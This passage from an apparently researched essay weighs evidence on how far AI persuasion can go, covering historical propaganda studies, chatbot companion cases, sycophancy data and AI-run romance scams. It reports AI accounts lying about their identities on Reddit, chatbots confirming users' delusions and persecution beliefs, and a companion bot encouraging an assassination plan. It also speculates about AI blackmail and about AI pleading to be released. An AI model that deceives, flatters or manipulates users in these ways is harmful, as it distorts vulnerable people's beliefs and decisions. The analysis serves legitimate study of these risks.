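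The AI accounts lied freely. One pretended to be a rape victim, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The experiment was unethical, and the researchers abandoned it after a public backlash. The audience was also unusually receptive, since people go to that forum to hear the other side. But the result is informative because the AI's advantage held outside a survey, among people who were already paying attention. That advantage may have been larger because the AI was free to lie.

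In the UBI experiment, people barely responded to eight weeks of passing remarks but changed their minds considerably in one proper conversation. Velez and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of volunteers, so the kind of person who volunteers can't explain the tenfold gap between stealth and open persuasion. This helps address a common suspicion among critics of survey experiments that volunteers are unusually easy to persuade, as well as Tadepalli's suggestion that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

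Volunteers of every kind may still be easier to persuade than people who don't volunteer. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters Velez and colleagues emailed used the chatbot. Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people recruited through a paid survey site were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came from Meta's advertisements.

The effect of competing messages is even harder to assess. A voter in a real campaign hears from the other side, from friends and from the news, while people in most of these experiments heard one chatbot. If opposing arguments cancel out most of an AI's influence, its effect in an election could be close to zero even when everyone listens. None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to hear a second AI argue the opposite case, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from opposing arguments and how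 much from people not listening.

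## Historical evidence on propaganda, broadcasting and cults

Researchers cannot ethically try to persuade people to kill their neighbours or leave their families for a cause, so evidence about persuasion that extreme has to come from history. History also includes propagandists who silenced every rival, which none of the field experiments could reproduce. But successful propagandists usually had advantages besides words. The Nazi Party won under 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932. Hitler gave hundreds of speeches in between, but unemployment also climbed to about six million. Crediting the speeches with the gain therefore requires evidence that the party would not have won those votes without them.

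Historians and economists try to do this by finding accidents that brought a message to some places and not others. For example, a hill might block a radio signal to one village but not the next, or one town's cable company might add a news channel a year before the neighbouring town's does. If the accident had nothing to do with politics, the places with and without the message resemble the treatment and control groups in an experiment.

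### The persuasion rate

A small change in a vote can hide a powerful message that few people heard. Economists therefore often report a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change their behaviour among those whom the message reached and had not already convinced. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow give the formula in their 2010 survey, *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*:

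f = (y<sub>T</sub> − y<sub>C</sub>) ÷ ((e<sub>T</sub> − e<sub>C</sub>) × (1 − y<sub>0</sub>))

Here y<sub>T</sub> and y<sub>C</sub> are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, e<sub>T</sub> and e<sub>C</sub> are the shares who receive the message, and y<sub>0</sub> is the share who would do it with no message.

Their example is a leaflet that urges people to vote. Turnout is one percentage point higher in the treatment group than in the control group, which sounds feeble. But only 10% of the treatment group received the leaflet, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. For a treatment group of 1,000 people, the sums are:

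1. The leaflet reached 100 people.
2. About 80 of them would have voted anyway, which leaves 20 to persuade.
3. Turnout rose by 1% of 1,000, or 10 people.
4. The leaflet persuaded 10 of the 20, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

The figure describes only the people the leaflet reached. If none of the other 900 would have responded to it, the rate for the whole group would be 10 out of 200 non-voters, or 5%. The figure can mislead even for the people reached. As Jun and Lee (2018) point out in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the formula takes the effect from the people reached but often takes the share already convinced from everyone. The result need not be the true rate for either group, and it can even exceed 100%.

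Another measure is how many of the people who acted did so because of the message. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, call this the backward persuasion rate. Of the 90 people who received the leaflet and voted, 10 (11%) did so because of it. The same leaflet therefore has a persuasion rate of 50% or 11%, depending on the measure, and historical studies report figures of both kinds.

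DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate persuasion rates for many earlier studies.

| Message | What it persuaded people to do | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing in New Haven, 1998 | Vote | 15.6% |
| Free subscription to *The Washington Post*, 2005 | Support the Democrat for governor | 19.5% |
| An independent Russian television station, 1999 | Vote for parties opposed to Putin | 7.7% |
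| A newspaper's endorsement of Al Gore that readers expected, 2000 | Support Gore | 2.0% |
| A newspaper's endorsement of Gore that surprised readers, 2000 | Support Gore | 6.5% |
| A doorstep appeal for a university research centre, 2004 | Give money | 29.7% |

The endorsements are relevant to the bandwidth argument because naming one of two candidates takes a single bit. Readers who already know which candidate their newspaper will back learn almost nothing from the endorsement, and few of them change their minds. A surprising endorsement is just as short, but readers learn more from it and about three times as many are persuaded.

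Hours of political television can have less effect than that one bit. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) examines whether televised election debates make people's voting intentions more likely to match their eventual votes, and estimates that the persuasion rate is at most about 3%.

### Fox News

The persuasion rate comes from a study of Fox News, the conservative American cable channel that began broadcasting in October 1996. By November 2000 about a fifth of towns with cable could receive it. Availability depended largely on when each cable company signed a contract, so neighbouring towns often differed. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel than in towns without it. The towns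 that got Fox had not been shifting towards the Republicans beforehand.

Turning this into a persuasion rate requires knowing how many people watched. If a viewer is anyone who recalls tuning in during the past week, Fox persuaded 3% to 8% of the viewers who were not already voting Republican. The rate rises to 11% to 28% if viewers are only those whose diaries show at least one full half-hour in the week, because the same number of votes is then attributed to far fewer people. Every persuasion rate from history calls for caution, since the result depends heavily on how the audience is measured and few historians have even one good measure.

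DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in the 2000 election. George W. Bush won the presidency by 537 votes in Florida, so Fox probably changed the outcome even though it didn't change how the great majority of its viewers voted.

Fox's effect did not fade between 2000 and 2004. It should have faded if viewers understood that the channel leaned to the right and learned to discount what they heard on it. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used different data and found an effect of about the same size in 2000, which had grown by 2008 as the channel gained viewers and moved further to the right.

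### Hitler's speeches

German officials thought Hitler's oratory so dangerous that Bavaria banned him from speaking in public in 1925, and much of the rest of the country followed. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years he made 455 public appearances, before audiences totaling at least 4.5 million.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether Hitler's campaign appearances won votes. They could not simply compare places he visited with places he didn't, because he favoured large towns and close contests. So they estimated how likely each of about 1,000 counties was to get a visit, based on its size, its past votes, the distance to the nearest airfield and other factors. They then paired each county he visited with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and compared how the vote changed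 in each.

Most of the estimated effects on votes and turnout were within one percentage point of zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, their vote grew slightly less in the counties Hitler visited than in the others.

The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. The president, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself. Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances around the country, but lost by 16 points. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*, the appearances gained him one or two percentage points in the places where he spoke.

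Low bandwidth probably does not explain such weak results. Hitler often spoke for about two hours. At 13 bits per second, that is about 94,000 bits, more than eight times what a listener could take in during a 14-minute conversation.

However, the design compares places near a speech with places further away, so it would miss any effect that spread evenly across Germany, for example through newspapers. Selb and Munzert doubt that much of the effect spread this way, because most of the press was regional and the Nazis' own paper had few readers. Opponents may also have campaigned harder wherever Hitler was due to speak and cancelled out his gains. And the speeches might have raised money or recruited activists, which an election result in one county would not show.

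### Radio before and after Hitler took power

German radio switched from favouring the Nazis' opponents to favouring the Nazis during the party's rise, which makes it an unusually good test of broadcast propaganda. Until 1929 it carried little political content. The government then introduced political news that favoured the democratic parties and kept the Nazis off the air. On 30 January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

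*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) estimates the strength of the radio signal in each district from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. It compares how the Nazi vote changed in districts with good and bad reception. As a check, it does the same for the 1928 election, when radio was still apolitical, and finds that reception made no difference to the Nazi vote.

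| | September 1930 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled political news | The democratic government | The Nazis |
| Nazi share of the vote | 18.2% | 43.9% |
| Estimated share without radio | 22.3% | 41.0% |
| Persuasion rate | 36.8% | 9.8% |

The democratic government's broadcasts were therefore more persuasive than those of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Adena and colleagues suggest several reasons. The Nazi campaign of 1933 was shorter and was aimed at poor workers, who rarely owned a radio. It is also easier to put voters off a party than to win them over, since voters who are put off can just stay at home. Both persuasion rates assume four listening voters for every radio subscription and would change if that assumption were wrong.

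The Nazi vote share rose by almost 11 percentage points between November 1932 and March 1933, and radio accounts for about a quarter of that rise. During the same period, the government suspended civil liberties and arrested the Communist leaders, and Nazi violence spread across the country.

Radio seems to have mattered more for joining the Nazi Party than for voting. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of the new members in the first months of Nazi control to the broadcasts. This is a share of new members, not of listeners, and part of it may have little to do with belief. Party membership suddenly helped people's careers, and radio owners would have learned this sooner.

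The effects of the later broadcasts depended heavily on the audience. Adena and colleagues counted how many Jews the authorities deported from each city in the years before 1942, when deportation still relied largely on ordinary Germans denouncing their neighbours. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger led to 21% more deportations. The effect was several times as large in cities where a mob had attacked the Jewish population during the Black Death, almost six centuries earlier. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time but no such attack, a stronger signal led to 28% fewer deportations.

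The fall in denunciations in the more tolerant cities suggests that the broadcasts did more than signal that people could persecute Jews without punishment. That signal alone might have had no effect there, but it should not have reduced denunciations. Some listeners seem to have heard the propaganda, disbelieved it and thought worse of the regime. Jun and Lee's method for setting bounds on a persuasion rate would not work here, because it assumes that a message never makes anyone less likely to do what it urges.

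### Schooling under the Nazis

Unlike adults in 1933, children had not yet formed their opinions, and the Nazis controlled their schools, their youth organisations and most of what they read and heard for up to 12 years. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) looked for the effects in surveys of Germans carried out in 1996 and 2006. People who grew up under the regime were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme antisemitic views. People who had been adults under the regime were less antisemitic than those who had been children.

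These beliefs had lasted at least half a century, through military defeat, the exposure of the Holocaust and decades of official condemnation. By comparison, GPT-4o's effect on political opinions in Hackenburg's British experiment shrank by more than half within a month. The increase in antisemitism was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before the First World War, where parents and neighbours were presumably more likely to back up what teachers taught.

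Voigtländer and Voth cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of the uniforms, the marches and the fear of standing out. Still, schooling works mostly through speech and print, at the same number of bits per second as conversation. A child who is in class five hours a day for 200 days a year hears as much in one year as someone could in more than 4,000 conversations of 14 minutes each. If low bandwidth sets any limit here, years of schooling are enough to overcome it.

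### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the killing. The Journalist's Resource quotes Kofi Annan's view, as secretary-general of the United Nations, that hate media "played an instrumental role in laying the groundwork for genocide".

Rwanda's hills leave some villages with good radio reception and others nearby with almost none. Yanagizawa (2009), in an early draft of *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this difference to estimate the station's effect. In the version published in 2014, Yanagizawa-Drott compared the number of people prosecuted for violence in each village and concluded that the broadcasts were responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence.

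More than half of the station's effect on militia violence occurred in villages near those with reception, not in the villages with reception themselves. The killing that the broadcasts started spread to places they didn't reach, presumably because militias recruited and travelled.

The broadcasts may also have worked without changing anyone's opinion of the Tutsi. Yanagizawa-Drott's 2012 version includes a model in which radio helps people coordinate. A man who will join an attack only if many others do waits until he expects them to turn up. A broadcaster can tell him they will in very few bits, and he knows that his neighbours have heard it too. A chatbot talking to each person in private would have more difficulty coordinating them, because nobody would know what it had told the others.

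The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio was a main cause. He interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, and most described being drawn in by neighbours, local officials and armed groups who came to the door, often with threats. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) quotes his argument that radio messages "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence", and points out that an estimate of the radio's average effect can't disprove it. That is right, because the hills affected only which villages could receive the radio signal, and every village was in a country where the army and government were organising the killing.

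Gordon Danning's (2018) more damaging objection is that a map of where people could receive a station does not show who listened to it. Danning also argues from other evidence about Rwanda that the station may have contributed little to the violence. If villages with good reception also differed in other ways that made violence more likely, such as being easier for militias to reach, comparing villages by how much the hills blocked reception would not isolate the station's effect. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure is the best available estimate, but it deserves less confidence than the one for Fox News, which is based on much better data on viewers and votes.

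If the estimate is roughly right, the broadcasts caused only about a tenth of the violence and still led some 51,000 people to take part in a genocide. A persuader can therefore do enormous harm with very little control over a population.

### Cults and prisoners of war

Mass media reach people for a few hours a day at most, while religious movements and prison camps can work on someone from morning until night. In the 1970s, many parents believed that groups such as the Unification Church had brainwashed their children.

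The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this belief in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) by following about 1,000 people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Around 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

If a weekend workshop includes 20 hours of talks and conversation, the church has more than 80 times as long as a 14-minute chat, with enthusiastic members there to answer every doubt. The people who came had also shown some interest by accepting the invitation. Nine out of ten still went home, which is strong evidence that the church had no technique that worked on whoever attended.

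It is much weaker evidence that such persuasion is harmless, because a persuader who can keep inviting people doesn't need a high success rate. A church that keeps 4% of its guests gains up to 40 committed members from every 1,000. That rate is 400 times the one in 10,000 that could be enough for an AI with a million listeners. The comparison makes the AI's task look easier than it would be, since its listeners would not have volunteered for a weekend of religious talks.

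The word "brainwashing" became popular during the Korean War, after the American journalist Edward Hunter used it in 1950 to describe Chinese methods of changing people's beliefs. In the prison camps, Chinese captors gave American prisoners political lectures, made them write confessions, and controlled their food, mail and contact with one another. When the war ended, 21 Americans refused to go home and about 4,400 returned, so the captors had won over roughly one prisoner in 200. Most of the 21 later left China.

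Even those 21 may not all have been converts. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and feared punishment, and the Black soldiers among them would have gone back to a segregated country. Many more prisoners signed petitions or recorded broadcasts for their captors without adopting their politics. The captors were fairly good at getting prisoners to do small things under pressure but bad at changing their beliefs.

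In the same war, far more prisoners on the other side refused to go home. About 14,000 of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners held by the United Nations forces chose to go to Taiwan instead of returning to Communist China. Many had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists defeated it, and anti-Communist prisoners ran parts of the camps and beat or killed people who wanted to go home. The camps also held lectures, but it would be a mistake to credit the result to them, given the prisoners' prior sympathies and the violence.

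Jonestown is the hardest case for the view that words cannot lead people to their deaths. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at his settlement in Guyana. About a third were children, who had no choice, and armed guards surrounded the adults. Jones had spent years building his followers' devotion before moving them to a remote jungle, where he controlled their passports and news. The deaths count against Bryan Caplan's suggestion that no amount of time might be enough to do this, at least for some people whom a persuader has cut off from everyone else, but they don't refute his claim about ten words or ten seconds.

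### Does propaganda only tell people what they already think?

Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that propaganda works mainly when it matches what its audience already believes or wants. On this reading, Hitler gained followers by voicing resentments that many Germans already had. Nazi propaganda mostly failed where it went against people's views or experience, as Mercier's theory of vigilance predicts. For example, it did not persuade Germans to accept the killing of disabled people, and it could not sustain their confidence in victory once the army began to lose.

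The explanation that propaganda works by matching existing beliefs can be made to fit almost any successful campaign, because almost any population contains some people already inclined towards almost any message. A fair test therefore needs a measure of that inclination from before the campaign. Adena and colleagues used fourteenth-century massacres and votes from 1924 to measure earlier antisemitism, and their results support Mercier well. The broadcasts persuaded people where antisemitism was already strong and backfired where it had historically been weak.

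Other cases fit Mercier's account less well. In 1930 the German government's broadcasts held back the party whose support was growing fastest, and more than a third of the listeners they could have persuaded responded. Mercier could plausibly reply that most Germans still distrusted extremists, so the broadcasts reinforced what the majority already believed. If so, a broadcaster can still change an election by choosing which of its audience's existing beliefs to strengthen.

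The evidence on Fox News is ambiguous. The channel raised turnout most in Democratic districts, apparently by getting conservatives there to vote, which is consistent with Mercier's view. But it also helped Republican Senate candidates it barely covered, and DellaVigna and Kaplan take this as a sign that viewers' general political outlook had shifted.

Children who grew up under the Nazis are the hardest case for Mercier's argument. A six-year-old has few political beliefs for propaganda to match and no independent source to check it against. The argument applies best to people who already know something about the subject and can hear other views. It applies much less to someone who first learns about a subject from a single trusted source, as many adults now do when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness or law.

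### What history adds to the bandwidth argument

Ordinary speech, print and radio have been enough to help organise mass murder. Radio is a particularly poor channel for a persuader because everyone hears the same words and nobody can reply, so the speaker learns nothing about individual listeners. It still did great damage, which is strong evidence against the idea that a slow channel makes a persuader harmless.

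In nearly every case, though, the persuaders had advantages besides their words. The Nazis and the Rwandan extremists had armed men. Nazi teachers and broadcasters faced no legal opposition, Jones had isolated his followers, and the Unification Church drew its few recruits from people curious enough to spend a weekend with it. The only one of these advantages Fox News had over its rivals was viewers who chose to watch, and its effect was under one percentage point.

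An AI restricted to text would start without most of this help, and words alone can supply some kinds more easily than others. It could not post guards at the door or shut down newspapers. But it could find people who already sympathise by holding a large number of conversations, and an AI companion could encourage a lonely person to stop talking to friends. If it learned something a person wanted to keep secret, it could also threaten to reveal it.

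We can't infer from human history what a much stronger persuader would achieve with the same channel, because no propagandist has ever held a separate conversation with each of a million people, remembered them all and tested which arguments worked. The records also overrepresent famous successes, because few people write books about preachers who failed to attract followers.

Selb and Munzert found that Hitler, one of the most celebrated orators in history, barely shifted the vote in the towns where he spoke. This hints that differences in skill between human speakers may matter less than people think, and that extra skill may add little. But the comparison covers only the range from an ordinary politician to Hitler, and experts disagree about whether the best humans are anywhere near the limit of persuasion.

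## Case reports and usage data from deployed chatbots

Hundreds of millions of people now talk privately with chatbots, some for hours a day over weeks or months. Most persuasion experiments are too short to capture what happens in such long relationships, so the evidence comes from users' accounts, court cases and company records. These sources document what people said and did but rarely show what they would have done without the chatbot.

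### People who became attached to a chatbot

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that he believed LaMDA, a language model he had been testing, was sentient. By his account, LaMDA asked for a lawyer and he invited one to speak with it. Google put him on leave and fired him the following month.

Nobody had built LaMDA to recruit defenders, and it communicated only through text. But Lemoine, an ordained priest, said that his view of LaMDA rested on his religious beliefs, so the conversations may not have had to change his mind much. Google said that hundreds of its staff had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. One case is too little to estimate a rate reliably, but an AI that talks to millions of people could win defenders even at a very low rate.

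*How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI* (2023) is an engineer's account of falling in love with a chatbot. He posted it under the name blaked on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI. He had worked in technology for over a decade, had studied AI safety for years and knew how language models work. When he read about Lemoine, he thought Lemoine had gone "completely bonkers". The chatbot he later fell in love with was "Charlotte", a character he had created on Character.AI, a service that lets users design chatbots with their own personalities. Within days he was talking to Charlotte for hours without a break. Charlotte asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment, and he began planning to build a model with a better memory for it to run on.

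Charlotte could not build up a detailed picture of blaked, because he had created it with one sentence and it lost what he had told it half an hour earlier. Blaked did much of the tailoring himself by regenerating replies that made no sense until he got one that impressed him. In Hackenburg's experiments a second model picked the most persuasive of 12 drafts, whereas blaked picked for himself, and he knew his own tastes better than any AI could have.

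Blaked's infatuation ended when he restarted the conversation with the same opening sentence and Charlotte began describing ways to manipulate people emotionally. He wrote that if Charlotte had been a far more capable AI, he might have been unable to resist letting it out. He was guessing about himself, since he had no access to the model, and he in fact published a warning. One reader who tried Charlotte complained that it mostly paraphrased what he told it, while another had fallen for several Character.AI chatbots and was trying to give them up.

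Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-plays are even weaker evidence. He played a confined AI and persuaded some of the other players to release him, but he kept the conversations secret, only a handful of people took part, and all of them knew that no real AI would get out.

### Delusion and self-harm

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after talking extensively with a Character.AI chatbot. The chatbot was playing Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*, according to *Mind Hacked by AI*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. His mother sued the company, alleging that it had designed a product that made her son dependent on it and had failed to protect him.

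In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several similar ones, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

A British criminal court heard evidence about a chatbot's role in a crime. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika, and it had encouraged him when he described his plan. The judge who sentenced him cited psychiatric evidence that he was lonely, depressed and suicidal, and therefore vulnerable to the chatbot's influence. Chail had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family before he used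 the app, so the chatbot didn't give him the idea, but it may have made him more likely to act on it.

The best-documented case of delusion is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. The New York Times examined his full conversation with ChatGPT in August 2025. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, Brooks came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened the security of the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him.

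ChatGPT wrote over a million words in the conversation, which would take about 70 hours to read at Brysbaert's average reading speed. Those words carried about five million bits of information, nearly 600 times as much as a 14-minute chat.

Brooks gave up the belief after describing his discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. A few sentences were enough to end a belief built over a million words, probably because they came from a source that had played no part in building it. This fits the earlier evidence that a persuader's influence depends heavily on whether the listener hears from anyone else.

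### How agreement can build a belief

The most common explanation for cases like this is flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, and it doesn't require the AI to have any goal. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often train one model to predict which replies people will prefer, then train the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

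In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered people too much. Users had posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone for coming off their medication. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its own testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in small trials seemed to like it.

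A simple calculation shows how agreement could turn a passing suspicion into a firm belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him. He asks a chatbot, which agrees that their behaviour looks suspicious. He treats this as weak evidence, twice as likely if the plot is real as if it isn't, so his estimate rises to about 2%. But he keeps asking about new incidents and counts each reply as fresh evidence:

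| Times the chatbot agrees | His estimate that the plot is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not there was a plot, its replies are not evidence, and he should still put the probability of a plot at 1%. The replies also contain no information in Shannon's sense, because anyone who knew the chatbot could have predicted them. So a belief can grow through a channel that carries zero bits per second if the listener mistakes agreement for evidence, and low bandwidth does not protect against this kind of influence.

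Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or with its researchers, found a similar pattern in real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They had an AI sort and summarise about 7,200 conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Claude most often created this risk by endorsing what the user already believed, and it rarely invented facts. In most of these conversations, the risk grew as the user built on each endorsement. Some users who believed people were persecuting them asked "am I crazy?", and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

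When a chatbot agrees with users, it pushes their beliefs further in the direction they have already chosen. The same chatbot may confirm one man's belief that he is a prophet and another's that his boss is spying on him. This is close to the opposite of arbitrary control, because the users supply the beliefs. An AI with a goal could still exploit agreement by confirming only the beliefs that served that goal.

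Researchers have begun to run long experiments on attachment to AI. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by Gausen about work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people. The researchers adjusted a language model's internals to make versions that were more or less relationship-seeking. Over the month, people sought more companionship from the AI even as they enjoyed it less. They became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking versions, rather than the most relationship-seeking ones. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit.

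The trial gives much better evidence that a chatbot's design affects how attached its users become than any individual case does, because the researchers controlled which version people used. It doesn't show that attachment leads to delusion or self-harm. Gausen says chatbots already feature in reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories, but that our understanding of the causal links is "still quite immature".

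Eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed anyone's view of universal basic income, but users seldom raised that subject. A lonely person, by contrast, may talk to a chatbot about their loneliness every day.

### How common such conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column below multiplies its percentages by 800 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users that Sharma and colleagues cite.

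| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't simply be added together.

The numbers are large, but they don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Many may have been ill before they started using it, and some may have turned to it for help. By a rough estimate, 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, 800 million people would have 200,000 new cases a year, or nearly 4,000 a week. Newspapers could therefore find many people who became psychotic while using ChatGPT even if it had never made anyone ill.

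The detection system also makes mistakes. OpenAI compares it to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. Suppose one user in 10,000 is psychotic or manic, and a system catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. Out of a million users, it would flag 100 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The reported rate would be about 0.11%, eleven times the true one. A real system also misses some people, which lowers the estimate.

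OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 made undesirable replies 65% to 80% less common in such conversations, but this doesn't measure the effect on users' health. A better test of causation would be to give the update to a random half of users first and see whether fewer of them later showed signs of psychosis than in the other half.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring influence. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations and rate their potential to weaken the user's judgement by distorting their beliefs about reality, taking over their moral judgements, or making personal decisions for them.

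About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed potential for severe distortion of reality. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Potential is not the same as harm. A patient who relies on a doctor's advice gives the doctor a chance to mislead them, and usually comes to no harm. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that something had actually gone wrong:

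- In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some went on to end relationships, file documents or confront supposed conspirators, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.
- In 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. They made comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

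These figures may be too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't go back to tell it. They may also be too high, because an AI that reads a single conversation can't check whether someone's neighbour really is stalking them, or whether a couple would have separated anyway.

The AI's ratings are also less precise than they sound. They were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

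At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.048% would mean 48,000 conversations a day in which someone had adopted a distorted belief. That could cause a great deal of harm without any plan or superhuman skill. But it would hardly be control, because Claude's responses weren't aimed at getting anyone to do anything in particular.

Market pressure may make the problem worse. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. A model trained to predict which replies people would find helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes ranked riskier replies higher. The share of risky conversations in the rated set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but nobody knows why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started giving feedback.

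### Romance scams

Criminals use long text conversations to defraud people, which shows that serious harm doesn't need a faster channel. SecurityBrief UK's *AI-fuelled romance scams spread beyond dating apps* (2026) reports that British victims of romance scams lost £20.5 million in the first half of 2025, across almost 3,000 cases. At one bank, the average victim lost £7,500 over 11 payments, with a chance to reconsider before each new one. These sums are far larger than the few pence at stake in the donation experiment.

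Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, mostly low-level scammers who were themselves victims of human trafficking. The scams follow three stages:

1. Workers message large numbers of strangers, find out each one's age, job, family and daily routine, and drop those who seem unpromising.
2. Over weeks or months they build a friendship or romance, often with scripts that they copy and paste.
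3. Managers take over and persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment platform, which at first displays false profits and often lets the victim withdraw a little.

Most strangers presumably never reach the third stage. The victims are also responding to the false profits and early withdrawals, not just to words.

Language models could do much of this work. At one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on the first two stages, which consist almost entirely of text conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers already use language models widely. However, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found that models still need human scammers to guide them, according to Decision Marketing's *Love hurts*.

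To compare an AI with human scammers, Gressel and colleagues told 22 people they would chat with two strangers for a week. One was a human operator and the other a language model set up to text like a person. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human operators, a difference of about six people. The trial covered only the trust-building stages, so it didn't test whether an AI would get more people to hand over their savings.

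The AI in the scam trial imitated human texting patterns. In the experiment with world championship debaters, AI lost its lead when researchers limited it to human length and speed. If the scam result holds up in a larger trial, it would suggest that an AI can be better than people at winning trust even without sending more text.

Winning trust also makes it easier to learn about the victim. AISI ran games in which 16,000 people had a reason to withhold information from their partner if that partner was an AI. Gausen reports that the models were superhuman at extracting that information.

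Tests of how much language models help criminals have given more reassuring results. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation of 14 models on tasks such as romance scams and impersonating a chief executive. The models posed about the same risk as a basic internet search, although open models without safeguards were riskier than closed ones. This doesn't contradict Gressel's trial, because a criminal may learn little about running a scam from a chatbot yet still benefit greatly from having one talk to the victims. AISI's evaluation also left out AI agents, which can carry out many steps by themselves.

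Safety filters are a poor defence against romance scams. Gressel and colleagues tried three popular filters, and none detected any of the scam conversations, because a friendly message from a scammer looks much like one from a friend.

### Undisclosed persuasion and other deliberate uses

In the University of Zurich's secret test on Reddit, the AI tailored some replies using a second model's guesses about the other user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their past posts. As in Hackenburg's experiments, personal details added little. According to the researchers' unpublished draft, about 18% of the tailored replies earned a "delta", the mark that users of the forum award when someone changes their view, compared with 17% of replies without personal details and about 3% for human users.

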